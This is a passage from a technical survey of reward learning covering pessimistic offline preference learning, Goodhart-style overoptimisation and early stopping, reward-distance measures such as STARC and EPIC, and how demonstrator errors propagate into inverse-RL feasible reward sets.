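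The resulting regret is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n), times a coverage factor for the best policy. For fixed d, δ and coverage, four times as many comparisons halve this bound. The paper also proves that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The same guarantee holds relative to any other policy, with that policy's coverage factor, which helps when the data cover the best policy poorly. For example, a learner with no data on the best response can still do about as well as the best response that the data cover well.

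Coverage here requires data on each feature, which is a weaker requirement than data on each action. In the example with four options, nobody ever compares D with anything, but its coverage factor is close to 1 because its only feature is the one that n − 1 comparisons measured. The penalty on D therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The reward of A also depends on the first feature, which only one comparison measures however large n is, so the penalty on A doesn't shrink. The policy therefore chooses D when there is enough data.

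Comparisons measure only differences between options, so the learner also has to choose a baseline. Suppose a feature has the same value for both options. No comparison can measure its weight, so a learner that includes this weight in its uncertainty will treat both options as completely unknown, even though the feature can't affect which one is better. Subtracting a reference option's features from those of every option removes the shared feature, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the features that appear most often in the data as the reference.

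A 2026 result puts greedy and pessimistic policies side by side. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, study contextual bandits in which the learner sees numerical scores for responses to each prompt. Let e be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the data, ignoring any offset shared by all responses to a prompt. Their bounds are:

- greedy policy: regret ≤ 2e·√(C_all − 1)
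- pessimistic policy: regret ≤ 2e·√(C\* − 1)

C\* is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability that the best response appears in the data. C_all is similar, but for each prompt it uses the rarest response that any reward function in the learner's model class would rank first. Suppose that, for every prompt, the best response appears in the data half the time, and the rarest response that the model class could rank first appears one time in a thousand. Then C\* is 2 and C_all is 1000. With e = 0.01, the pessimistic policy loses at most 0.02 and the greedy policy at most 0.63. These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the greedy policy does worse, but the example with four options shows that it can.

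When the data contain only the best response, C\* is 1 and the pessimistic bound is zero, which the pessimistic policy achieves by repeating the data. Similarly, if a demonstrator always takes the same action in each state, a fully pessimistic learner copies the demonstrator because it has no basis for doing anything else. A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes covers more actions, which leaves a cautious learner some room to improve on the demonstrator.

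Pessimism also requires more information than greedy maximisation. Lee and colleagues point out that the learner must know how likely each response was to appear in the data and must have an upper limit on e. If no function in its model class fits the true reward, e can include an approximation error that the learner must bound in advance. A worst-case limit is always available, but it may be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

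### Where pessimism goes wrong

The guarantee assumes that rewards have a known limit. In the 2024 paper, Zhu and colleagues simulated a version of their hard example with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 options, and put no limit on the learned rewards. Both the pessimistic estimate and ordinary maximum likelihood did badly. They suggest the missing limit as the reason, which is plausible because subtracting a finite penalty has little effect on an estimate that grows towards infinity. The simulation used a single random seed, so it is only weak evidence about how often this happens.

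Iterative data smoothing is an alternative that doesn't need a confidence set. After each pass through the data, the program replaces each recorded answer with a mixture of the old answer and the model's prediction. For a pair that people compared many times, the model learns the right gap before the answers have changed much. For a pair with one comparison, the answer drifts towards "equally good" before the model has learned anything from it, so the estimated gap stays near its starting value of zero. In the same simulation, this method reached the best option. In a test on language models, a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the true reward. With ordinary training, this reward began to fall after a few thousand steps, while with smoothing it kept rising.

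Kim and colleagues construct a case in which pessimism leads to the wrong choice even with bounded rewards. There are three options (bad, fair and best), and the person always prefers the better of any two. Nearly all the comparisons are between bad and fair, a few are between fair and best, and none are between bad and best. The learner assumes the Bradley–Terry model and requires the three rewards to sum to zero and their squares to sum to at most 1.

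Since fair always beats bad, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between their rewards widens. The limit on the squared rewards stops the learner from widening every gap, so it widens this one nearly as far as the limit allows. The rewards end up near −0.7 for bad and 0.7 for fair, with best at around 0. According to the proof, a ratio of about 40 to 1 between the two kinds of comparison is enough to put fair above best. Pessimism can make this error worse, because best has the least data and so gets a penalty at least as large as fair's.

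The regret argument fails because its assumption that the true reward lies in the confidence set is false. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person who never makes a mistake must have infinitely large reward gaps, and no bounded set contains those. The error is therefore in the behavioural model, and pessimism about missing data isn't designed to handle it.

Kim and colleagues' method requires the reward to agree with each recorded comparison up to a chosen tolerance. When the required margin is small and positive, the method ranks the three options correctly. It has trouble when people contradict each other, because no reward can then agree with every answer by a positive margin. Requiring agreement without a margin pushes the method towards giving everything the same reward, so the person running it has to allow some disagreement. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the method improved faster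 with more data than the pessimistic estimate did, but the simulated people never made mistakes, which suits the method.

### Training a new policy on an old reward

Some systems learn the reward and the policy together. The policy acts, people judge what it did, and the reward model learns from those judgments. This corrects the reward in the states the policy has recently visited, so the reward can look excellent as long as that policy uses it. A new policy trained from scratch on that reward will pass through other states, where the reward may never have been corrected or may have drifted since it was corrected.

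*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues, 2022) trained new policies on rewards learned from preferences, in small tabular environments and simulated control tasks, and found that some rewards that had worked for the original policy failed for a new one. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and on which runs were in its data. The paper recommends training a new policy as a routine test of a learned reward. This is more demanding than measuring error on held-out data, because the new policy produces its own distribution of states and actions.

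### Stopping before the true return falls

The damage can also appear gradually within a single training run. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, for a wide range of environments and reward functions, optimising an imperfect reward often raises the true return up to a critical point and then lowers it.

Language-model training commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In a one-step task, the best policy for a learned reward r̂ under this penalty is found by multiplying each option's starting probability by exp(λ·r̂), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Zhu and colleagues use this form in their 2024 analysis. A larger λ means a weaker penalty and therefore more optimisation. Suppose a good option has true reward 1 and starting probability 50%, a useless option has 0 and 49.9%, and a trap has 0 and 0.1%. The learned reward is right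 about the first two options but assigns 2 to the trap. Its average error under the starting policy is 0.002.

| λ | Probability of the trap | Learned return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 45% | 1.44 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 86% | 1.86 | 0.14 |

At first the program mostly moves probability from the useless option to the good one, which is a real improvement. Once the useless option has almost no probability left, the only way to raise the learned return further is to move probability from the good option to the trap. The learned return rises throughout, so no one could tell from it alone when to stop. The penalty acts as a rough form of pessimism by keeping the policy near the data, but only if λ is small enough.

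*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the fall geometrically and derives an early-stopping method that provably avoids it, with bounds on the regret. We can work out the basic geometry by treating the two rewards and the occupancy measure as vectors with one entry per state-action pair. A small change in the policy moves the occupancy measure in some direction, and this raises the true return if that direction is less than 90° from the true reward. If the angle between the learned and true rewards is at most θ, a step at angle φ to the learned reward is at most φ + θ from the true one, so it is certain to raise the true return while φ is below 90° − θ.

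Early in training, the program can usually move almost straight towards higher learned reward. Later it runs into constraints (for example, probabilities can't go below zero) and has to move along them, so φ grows. A safe rule is to take the available step with the smallest φ and stop when that φ reaches 90° − θ.

The same angles bound the regret from stopping. The direction from the stopping point to the best policy was also available, so it makes an angle of at least 90° − θ with the learned reward, and hence at least 90° − 2θ with the true one. Two occupancy measures are at most √2 apart. For θ up to 45°, the regret is therefore at most √2·‖r‖·sin(2θ)/(1−γ), where ‖r‖ is the Euclidean length of the true reward vector. The bound is not tight. With one state, two actions worth 1 and 0, γ = 0.99 and θ = 10°, it allows a regret of 48 out of a possible 100.

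The rule also needs a value for θ, and a low average error on the data doesn't provide one. The angle θ weights every state-action pair equally, even those that rarely appear in the data. In the first example of this section, the average error is 0.001, but the learned and true rewards are about 45° apart.

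## Which reward errors change behaviour, and which are harmless?

The size of a reward error is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 100 creates large errors but changes no decision. In contrast, if the true reward is 0.01 for each step at the goal and the learned reward is −0.01, no entry is off by more than 0.02, yet the learned reward reverses the ranking of all policies. The regret bound 2ε/(1−γ) still holds, but with γ = 0.9 it is 0.4, while the best policy earns only 0.09. A more useful measure of error would ignore changes that can't affect behaviour and weight the rest by how much they affect it.

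### Changes that preserve the ranking of policies

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and redistribution over next states.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward, and therefore every return, by the same positive number.

**Potential shaping** adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Over a whole run, the additions come to

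[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀),

because everything except the starting term cancels. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount.

For example, let Φ be 10 at the robot's goal and 0 on the floor, with γ = 0.9. The step that reaches the goal now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, and each later step at the goal earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. A reward of 1 per step at the goal has become a single reward of 9 on arrival. The worst-case reward error is 9, so the basic bound allows a regret of up to 180, but the actual regret is zero.

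Adding a constant to every reward is also shaping, with the same Φ in every state. It is harmless only if runs never end or the constant continues after they end. Otherwise, longer runs collect more of it, which is how the always-positive rewards in imitation learning encouraged programs to loop.

**Redistribution over next states** changes how an action's reward depends on where the action leads, while keeping its average the same. Suppose walking reaches the goal only half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.5, and so does the reverse, so every policy has the same expected return under both. Transitions that never happen can have any reward, because they don't affect the average.

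(A learned reward that differs from the true one only in these ways can still fail if the environment or the discount factor later changes.)

Many more reward changes preserve the optimal policies but can alter how the other policies rank. Skalse and Abate show that one can pick any function of the state as the new optimal values, then set the rewards so that the originally optimal actions achieve those values and all other actions fall short. These changes are harmless if the planner always finds an optimal policy, but the result of a planner that stops early also depends on how the reward ranks suboptimal policies.

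### Building the STARC distance

*STARC* (standardised reward comparison; Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances between rewards. Each distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

1. **Remove shaping and redistribution.** Choose any fixed policy π, and let V(s) be its return from state s under the reward R in question. Replace the reward for each state and action with c(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s), averaging over next states s′. The averaging removes redistribution. Shaping lowers V(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the change in the reward.
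2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its length, which removes scaling. (If every entry is zero, leave it alone.)
3. **Measure.** Take the distance between the two standardised rewards. With ordinary Euclidean length, this is between 0 and 2.

The formula is one of several that work for the first step, and other measures of length are allowed. The quantity c(s,a) is how much better or worse it is to take action a once and then follow π than to follow π from the start.

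The robot from the earlier example now has a third action on the floor, standing still, and π is "always walk". Under the true reward, wandering or standing still once before walking lowers the return from 9 to 8.1, so c is −0.9 for both actions. c is zero for walking and at the goal. Scaling (−0.9, −0.9) to unit length gives (−0.71, −0.71). The table compares five learned rewards with the true one.

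| Learned reward (all others 0) | Worst-case reward error | c for wandering, standing | STARC distance | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 per step at the goal | 99 | −90, −90 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 on arrival at the goal | 9 | −0.9, −0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 per step at the goal, 0.45 for standing still | 0.45 | −0.9, −0.45 | 0.32 | 50% |
| −1 for wandering | 1 | −1, 0 | 0.77 | 100% |
| −1 per step at the goal | 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 2 | 100% |

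The last column gives the largest possible drop in true return from switching to a policy that the learned reward rates at least as highly as the current one. The drop is expressed as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, which is 9 here.

This is stricter than regret. In the third row, a perfect planner still always walks and loses nothing. But the learned reward gives 4.5 both to standing still forever and to wandering 91% of the time and walking 9%. Their true returns are 0 and 4.5, so a program that switched from the mixed policy to standing still would lose half of what is at stake.

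Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance d bounds this worst-case loss from both sides:

L·d ≤ worst-case loss ≤ U·d.

L and U are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the two rewards. For the robot's true reward, L = 0.5 and U = 2 work. In general, the theorems prove only that the constants exist, so a distance of 0.1 can't be converted directly into a percentage of return.

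The upper bound guarantees that when the distance is small, a policy change that does not lower the learned reward can reduce the true reward only slightly. The lower bound guarantees that when the distance is large, at least one such change would reduce the true reward substantially. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

The STARC distance is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the angle between the two rewards once the parts that can't affect the ranking are removed. In the table, the angles are 0°, 0°, 18°, 45° and 180°.

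### Why the earlier EPIC distance has weaker guarantees

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had already proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between rewards that ignores shaping and scaling. They wanted to compare rewards without training a policy or knowing the environment where it would be used. EPIC therefore removes shaping by averaging over states and actions drawn from a chosen distribution, whether or not the resulting transitions are possible. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewards with shaping removed. The distance is √((1−ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1.

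Gleave and colleagues prove that regret is at most 16K·‖R‖₂·D/(1−γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖₂ is the length of the true reward vector, and K is a coverage coefficient for the best policies under the two rewards. However, ‖R‖₂ includes rewards for transitions that never happen.

Suppose the robot can only walk or wander, and both the true and learned rewards assign 100 to wandering straight into the goal, which is impossible. The true reward also gives 1 per step at the goal, while the learned reward gives −1. With γ = 0.9 and equal weight on all eight combinations of state, action and next state, the EPIC distance is only 0.016, because both rewards share the impossible 100. The STARC distance is 2. A robot that maximises the learned reward wanders forever and loses 9, the most it can lose. Gleave and colleagues' bound on this loss still holds, but it is at least several hundred.

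Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC can fail like this in every environment. They also show that it gives no lower bound on the loss in policy quality. For example, two rewards could be zero except for one action in one state. One gives 1 if the action leaves the program where it is and 0.1 if it moves the program to the only other state, and the other does the reverse. Both rewards rank policies by how often the policies take that action, whatever the transition probabilities, yet the EPIC distance between the rewards is positive.

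Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that EPIC has no lower bound, but point out that no distance can have one for arbitrary environments. If actions make no difference in an environment, every policy earns the same and every reward is harmless. STARC has a lower bound because it is computed for a specific environment, so anyone who wants to use the reward in a different environment has to compute the distance again.

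*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. Its alternative, DARD, uses the environment's transition probabilities. But DARD has no proven regret bound, and Skalse and colleagues give an example in which impossible transitions still affect it.

Skalse and colleagues compared these distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. They measured how well each distance correlated with the regret of optimal policies:

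| Distance (Euclidean version) | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Raw difference between rewards | 0.30 |
| EPIC | 0.78 |
| DARD | 0.78 |
| STARC | 0.86 |
| STARC without normalising | 0.15 |

STARC's correlation also depends on how length is measured. It rose to 0.87 when sums of absolute values replaced Euclidean length. The best of the 223 measures tested, at 0.876, wasn't strictly a STARC distance because it removed shaping but not redistribution. However, it weighted transitions by their probability, which may have had a similar effect to removing redistribution.

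In larger tasks, the distance has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped version of itself, although the true distance is 0. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order, so they may be good enough for choosing between learned rewards. Computing the distance also requires the true reward, so STARC is mainly useful for benchmarks and theory, including results on how sensitive reward learning is to mistakes about the demonstrator.

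### What errors do during training

STARC covers every policy change that would increase the learned reward, but real training methods make only some of those changes. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient, the standard way to train language models on a reward. It repeatedly nudges the model's parameters in the direction that increases the expected learned reward. They conclude that an error can be harmful, benign or even beneficial, depending on the starting policy.

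Their theory covers a single prompt with a finite set of possible outputs. In the simplest version, each output has its own score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. Under policy gradient, the score changes at the rate

(probability of the output) × (its learned reward − the current average learned reward).

An output therefore gains quickly if it is both better than average and already common. A common, mediocre output can outpace a rare, excellent one. In one of their test runs, the best output has a reward of 1 and starts at 5%, a mediocre output has 0.8 and starts at 50%, and three bad outputs share the rest with rewards of −1. The initial average is 0, which gives these rates:

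| Output | Starting probability | Rate with the true reward | Rate if the mediocre output is scored −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad output | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the mediocre output's score grows eight times as fast as the best one's. The policy soon produces mostly the mediocre output, and the average reward approaches 0.8. By then the best output is very rare and its reward is only 0.2 above average, so progress nearly stops. Wrongly giving the mediocre output a learned reward of −1 is beneficial, because only the best output gains and training leads directly to it.

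Shang and colleagues prove that training on the wrong reward can save an arbitrarily large amount of time. If the best output starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) to get close to the best return, while training on the wrong reward takes at most on the order of 1/p. Because the exponents are close, the proven ratio grows slowly, rising by a factor of only 1.7 when the best output becomes a thousand times rarer. The actual delay could be longer, since these are only bounds.

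The same mechanism makes some errors harmful even when the best output still has the highest learned reward. If a common, bad output gets a mediocre score, training can stall on it. In the more familiar failure, a bad output gets the top score and the policy eventually settles on it.

Two kinds of error are usually harmless. An output whose learned reward is below the initial average generally doesn't gain probability, so how far below rarely matters unless the output is actually the best one. Errors on very improbable outputs also have little effect, because the rate at which an output's probability changes is multiplied by that probability.

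The result on improbable outputs requires the affected outputs to be very improbable at the start of training. It guarantees that the final policies differ by at most η in total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of outputs) only if the affected outputs start with a combined probability of at most 2η/(Δ·exp(10B²T)). Here Δ is the largest reward error, B is the largest length of an output's feature vector (1 in the simplest version), and T is the training time. With η = 0.01 and Δ = B = T = 1, this limit is about one in a million. Doubling the training time lowers it to about one in 24 billion.

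A rare, overrated output is much less dangerous in a short run of policy gradient than under a thorough optimiser. The trap in the previous section started at 0.1% and ended up with most of the probability because the policy there was the exact optimum under a weakening penalty, so an option's log-probability grew according to its reward, however rare the option was. Policy gradient would initially raise the trap's score more than 150 times more slowly than the good option's.

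Shang and colleagues also assume exact gradients and scores that are linear in fixed features. When outputs share features, training on one affects the others. Rewarding the mediocre output can help, and may be necessary, if it resembles the best one, but if their features point in opposing directions, the stall gets worse and can be permanent.

### Tests on language models

Researchers usually judge reward models for language models by ranking accuracy, or how often the reward model scores the preferred answer above the alternatives. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on each of 13 reward models, using another reward model to stand in for the true reward. They also tested a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answers score below the language model's average, since training shouldn't make those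 answers more likely.

Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, shows how unreliable both measures are:

| Language model | Change in true reward with internlm2-1_8b-reward | Range for the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.24 to +0.37 |
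| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | +0.35 to +0.46 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | +0.21 to +0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | +2.01 to +2.26 |

The reward model's ordinary accuracy was 82.8% in every case. It was the best of the 13 for OLMo but did very badly for the smaller Llama model, where a reward model with an accuracy of only 77.8% produced a gain of 0.40. Harm-aware accuracy didn't predict this failure either, since four reward models scored lower on that measure for the same Llama model and all four improved the true reward. This is good evidence that the effect of a reward depends on the starting policy, but weaker evidence that the theory identifies which errors matter.

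A second experiment tested the stalling mechanism more directly. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave 1 only when the response satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the partial reward could lead the model to learn only that one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned both constraints in about half the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of constraints that the model initially satisfied at different rates, the partial reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Stalling on mediocre outputs is therefore a real risk, but removing partial credit doesn't reliably solve the problem.

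### How this fits with the worst-case bounds

The basic bound on regret assumes that the planner fully maximises the learned reward. If it falls short of that maximum by δ, the bound in a one-step task is 2ε + δ, where ε is the largest error in the learned reward. A beneficial error makes ε larger and δ smaller. In the example with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, a policy that stalls on the mediocre output has ε = 0 and δ = 0.2, and its regret is 0.2. Scoring the mediocre output at −1 raises ε to 1.8, but the regret falls towards zero. The bound rises to at least 3.6, which is more than the largest possible loss of 2.

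The same error is severe by STARC's worst-case measure. The learned reward now gives the mediocre output and the bad ones the same score, so a policy could switch from the mediocre output to a bad one without lowering its learned reward, while losing 1.8 of a possible 2 in true reward, or 90%. Policy gradient doesn't make that switch in this example because the best output is available and its probability rises from the start. If the best output were unavailable, the learned reward would give no reason to prefer the mediocre output, with a true reward of 0.8, to a bad one at −1.

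A change that STARC ignores can still matter in training. Dividing every reward by 100 preserves the ranking of policies, but with a fixed learning rate it makes policy gradient 100 times slower. Shang and colleagues avoided this in their tests of reward models by rescaling the rewards in each batch. Requiring a small STARC distance is right when someone else may optimise the reward by an unknown method. For a single planned training run, the starting policy and the optimiser also matter, and a reward with a larger distance may give a better result.

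## How do errors about the demonstrator's behaviour become errors in the reward?

In the simplest case, the demonstrator is optimal, and the learner correctly assumes this but has limited data. The learner can be wrong about where actions lead and about which actions the demonstrator takes. Small errors about where actions lead usually cause small errors in the reward. But the learner is either right or wrong about whether the demonstrator takes an action, and one mistake of this kind can move the feasible reward set by the maximum possible distance.

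### A formula for every reward that fits

Metelli and colleagues gave an explicit formula for the feasible reward set in 2021. In a discounted task, the demonstrator's policy is optimal under a reward r exactly when r has the form

r(s,a) = −A(s,a)·N(s,a) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s′)].

Here N(s,a) is 1 if the demonstrator never takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. A(s,a) can be any non-negative number, V can be any function of the state, and E averages over the next states s′.

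The formula follows from the definition of optimality. Let V(s) be the demonstrator's return from state s, and let Q(s,a) be the return from taking action a once and then following the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is optimal, Q equals V for every action the demonstrator takes and is at most V for every other action. Writing A for the shortfall gives Q(s,a) = V(s) − A(s,a)·N(s,a). Q is also the immediate reward plus γ·E[V(s′)], so subtracting γ·E[V(s′)] gives the formula.

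The first term is a penalty on actions the demonstrator never takes. It can be any size, including zero, because watching someone avoid an action doesn't reveal how bad the action is. The remaining terms are harmless potential shaping, averaged over next states.

For the robot that always walks to the goal, with γ = 0.9, the true reward corresponds to V = 9 on the floor, V = 10 at the goal and a penalty of 0.9 for wandering. The formula gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for walking, 9 − 0.9 × 9 − 0.9 = 0 for wandering and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 at the goal. Setting V to zero everywhere and the penalty to 1 instead gives the reward that only punishes wandering.

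Lindner and colleagues adapted the formula to tasks with H undiscounted steps. The penalty, V and the reward can then change from step to step, and the shaping term becomes V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)], with V equal to zero after the last step. (Their paper prints a plus sign in front of the expectation, but it should be a minus.)

### From wrong estimates to a wrong reward

The formula uses only two facts about the world, namely which actions the demonstrator never takes and how likely each action is to lead to each next state. The learner has to estimate both. The error-propagation argument follows these estimates into the reward:

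1. Take the true reward and write it in terms of its penalties A and values V.
2. Keep A and V, but replace the two facts with the learner's estimates. The formula guarantees that the result, r̂, makes the estimated behaviour optimal in the estimated environment.
3. Subtract one reward from the other. V(s) cancels, which leaves only the effects of the two estimates.

The result is the 2021 theorem. For every true reward r there is a reward r̂ in the learner's set with

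|r(s,a) − r̂(s,a)| ≤ A(s,a)·W(s,a) + γ·|Σ (P(s′|s,a) − P̂(s′|s,a))·V(s′)|.

W(s,a) is 1 if the learner wrongly infers that the demonstrator takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. P and P̂ are the true and estimated probabilities of the next state. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the bound to several agents acting together.

In the second term, an error about the environment changes the learned reward in proportion to the difference in value between the action's possible outcomes. Suppose the learner thinks that walking reaches the goal 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot on the floor, when in fact walking always reaches the goal. The goal and the floor differ in value by 1, so the reward for walking changes by 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.09. If the learner instead believes that a failed walk ends in a pit with a value of 0, the change is ten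 times as large. In both cases, the learned reward for walking is higher than the true reward, which makes up for the imagined risk.

The first term is zero if, in each state, the learner identifies at least one action that the demonstrator takes and includes none that the demonstrator doesn't take. Missing some of the demonstrator's actions doesn't increase this term, because the learner's set of rewards still includes some that don't penalise those actions.

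This covers only one of two directions, which Lindner and colleagues compare to recall and precision. Recall means that every possible true reward has a close match in the learner's set, and precision means that every reward in the learner's set is close to a possible true one. Precision requires the learner to find every action that the demonstrator takes. Suppose the demonstrator chooses at random between two equally good paths, and the learner has seen it take only the left one. Some of the learner's rewards then penalise the right path, although no possible true reward does. A robot trained on one of these rewards still takes the left path and loses nothing. It is more dangerous for the learner to wrongly believe that the demonstrator takes a bad action, because the learned reward must then rate that action as highly as a good one.

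Lindner and colleagues give a different policy term, but their proof is invalid because it replaces two quantities by upper bounds and then subtracts one bound from the other. Their term multiplies A by the gap between the true and estimated probabilities of the action, which would make a rare mistake nearly harmless. A one-step task shows that the theorem fails. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the action that the demonstrator always takes and 0 for another, and the learner estimates that the demonstrator takes the second action 1% of the time. Their bound allows a reward error of at most about 0.01. However, the learner treats both actions as optimal, so it must give them equal rewards, and at least one of these is off by 0.5 or more.

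### How close are the true and learned sets?

Metelli and colleagues turned the argument into a continuity theorem in 2023. They measure the gap between two sets of rewards by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the closest reward in the other. The distance between two rewards is their largest difference over all states, actions and steps.

The theorem covers tasks with H steps and rewards between −1 and 1. It bounds the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated feasible sets by 2ρ/(1+ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states s, actions a and steps h, of

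(H − h + 1) × (M + D).

M is 1 if the learner is wrong about whether the demonstrator ever takes action a in state s at step h, and 0 otherwise. D is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities. The factor H − h + 1 is the number of steps remaining, including the current one, and appears because an error about where an action leads affects all the rewards that follow.

For example, suppose a task has ten steps, the learner has classified every action correctly, and D is at most 0.01. Then ρ is at most 0.1, and the two sets are at most 0.18 apart. So for each possible true reward, the learner's set contains a reward within 0.18 of it. If a planner knows the environment and maximises that reward, its regret is at most 3.6, by the earlier bound of 2Hε. Returns in this task can range from −10 to 10.

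The fraction 2ρ/(1+ρ) comes from keeping the learned reward between −1 and 1. Copying A and V into the estimated environment can produce a reward outside this range. In a ten-step example from the 2023 paper, the estimated transition probabilities are the reverse of the true ones, and a reward of 0 becomes −9. The proof therefore scales down the whole learned reward to fit, which preserves the optimal policies but adds a little error.

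The theorem guarantees nothing once the learner has misclassified a single action. The reward that is zero everywhere belongs to every feasible set, and no reward between −1 and 1 is more than 1 away from it, so the sets are never more than 1 apart. One misclassified action makes ρ at least 1, and then the bound is at least 1 too. (This also rescues the theorem from a slip in its proof, which puts the largest possible penalty at half its actual size.)

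Even when the two sets of rewards are close, the learner may choose the wrong reward from its set, such as one that is zero everywhere. The 2023 paper leaves open how its guarantee relates to the single reward that a particular selection rule picks.

### One slip

The theorem uses the yes-or-no quantity M because any action an optimal demonstrator takes, however rarely, must be one of the best. But this makes the method extremely sensitive to slips when the demonstrator is imperfect.

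Suppose the robot's demonstrator walks 999 times and wanders once by mistake. The learner estimates a 99.9% chance of walking, which is close to the intended 100%. But wandering now counts as an action the demonstrator takes, so its penalty disappears from the formula. As a result, every reward in the learner's set makes wandering exactly as good as walking.

The feasible reward closest to the true one gives −0.45 for walking, 0.45 for wandering and 0.55 for each step at the goal, each off by 0.45. Under this reward, walking to the goal and wandering forever tie, as in the worst case of the basic bound, so the robot may wander forever, with a regret of 9. A program that copied the estimated behaviour would have a regret of only about 0.0009.

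In a more extreme case from the 2023 paper, one demonstrator always takes the first action in a certain state, and another sometimes takes a second action. Suppose the rewards are 1 for the first action and −1 for the second, which is in the first demonstrator's feasible set. The second demonstrator's feasible set requires the two rewards to be equal, and the closest such pair is 0 and 0. The sets are therefore 1 apart, the largest possible distance, no matter how rarely the second demonstrator takes the second action.

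More data makes this problem worse. If the demonstrator slips on 1% of visits to a state, the learner has a 37% chance of seeing no slip in 100 visits and less than a 1% chance in 500. If slips can lead to any action in any state, the learner eventually sees every action in every state and has to treat them all as optimal, which leaves only rewards under which all policies are equally good.

States that never appear in the data cause a similar problem. A learner that gives all actions equal probability in such a state has to treat every one as optimal. This is one reason the feasible set is hard to learn in large environments. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, prove that the number of demonstrated actions a learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This holds even if the demonstrator never randomises, the learner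 can ask for an action in any state, and the rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. They also give a method that avoids this dependence when the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy.

Lazzati and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no test with a degree of compatibility between a reward and the demonstrations. A natural measure is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best return. The demonstrator who wanders once in a thousand choices falls short by about 0.0009 under the true reward, so a learner that tolerates a shortfall of 0.001 keeps the true reward in its set. But the scale of the rewards must be fixed. Otherwise, a reward of −0.0001 for each step at the goal also passes, because the demonstrator loses only about 0.0009 by going there, and a robot that maximises this reward wanders forever.

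### Where continuity fails

The continuity theorem lets the reward take a separate value for every state, action and step. But people often restrict the reward to make it simpler or less ambiguous. The 2023 paper shows that three common restrictions can destroy continuity, even when the learner knows exactly which actions the demonstrator takes.

**Rewards that depend only on the state.** Ng and Russell used such rewards, as did Abbeel and Ng. Consider a task with two steps. At the first step, the demonstrator presses a left or a right button, and at the second step receives the reward of either a red or a blue room. The right button leads to each room half the time. The demonstrator always presses left, and the learner knows this, but it slightly misjudges where the left button leads:

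| | True environment | Learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that left leads to red | 1/2 + ε/4 | 1/2 − ε/4 |
| Chance that right leads to red | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| What pressing left implies | red is at least as good as blue | blue is at least as good as red |

The two estimates for the left button differ by ε in total across both rooms. Both buttons belong to the same state and carry the same immediate reward, so only the rooms can explain the choice. In the true environment, left is better than right by (ε/4) × (red − blue). Left is optimal only if this is at least zero, so red must be worth at least as much as blue. In the estimated environment the sign of the difference flips, so left is optimal only if blue is worth at least as much as red.

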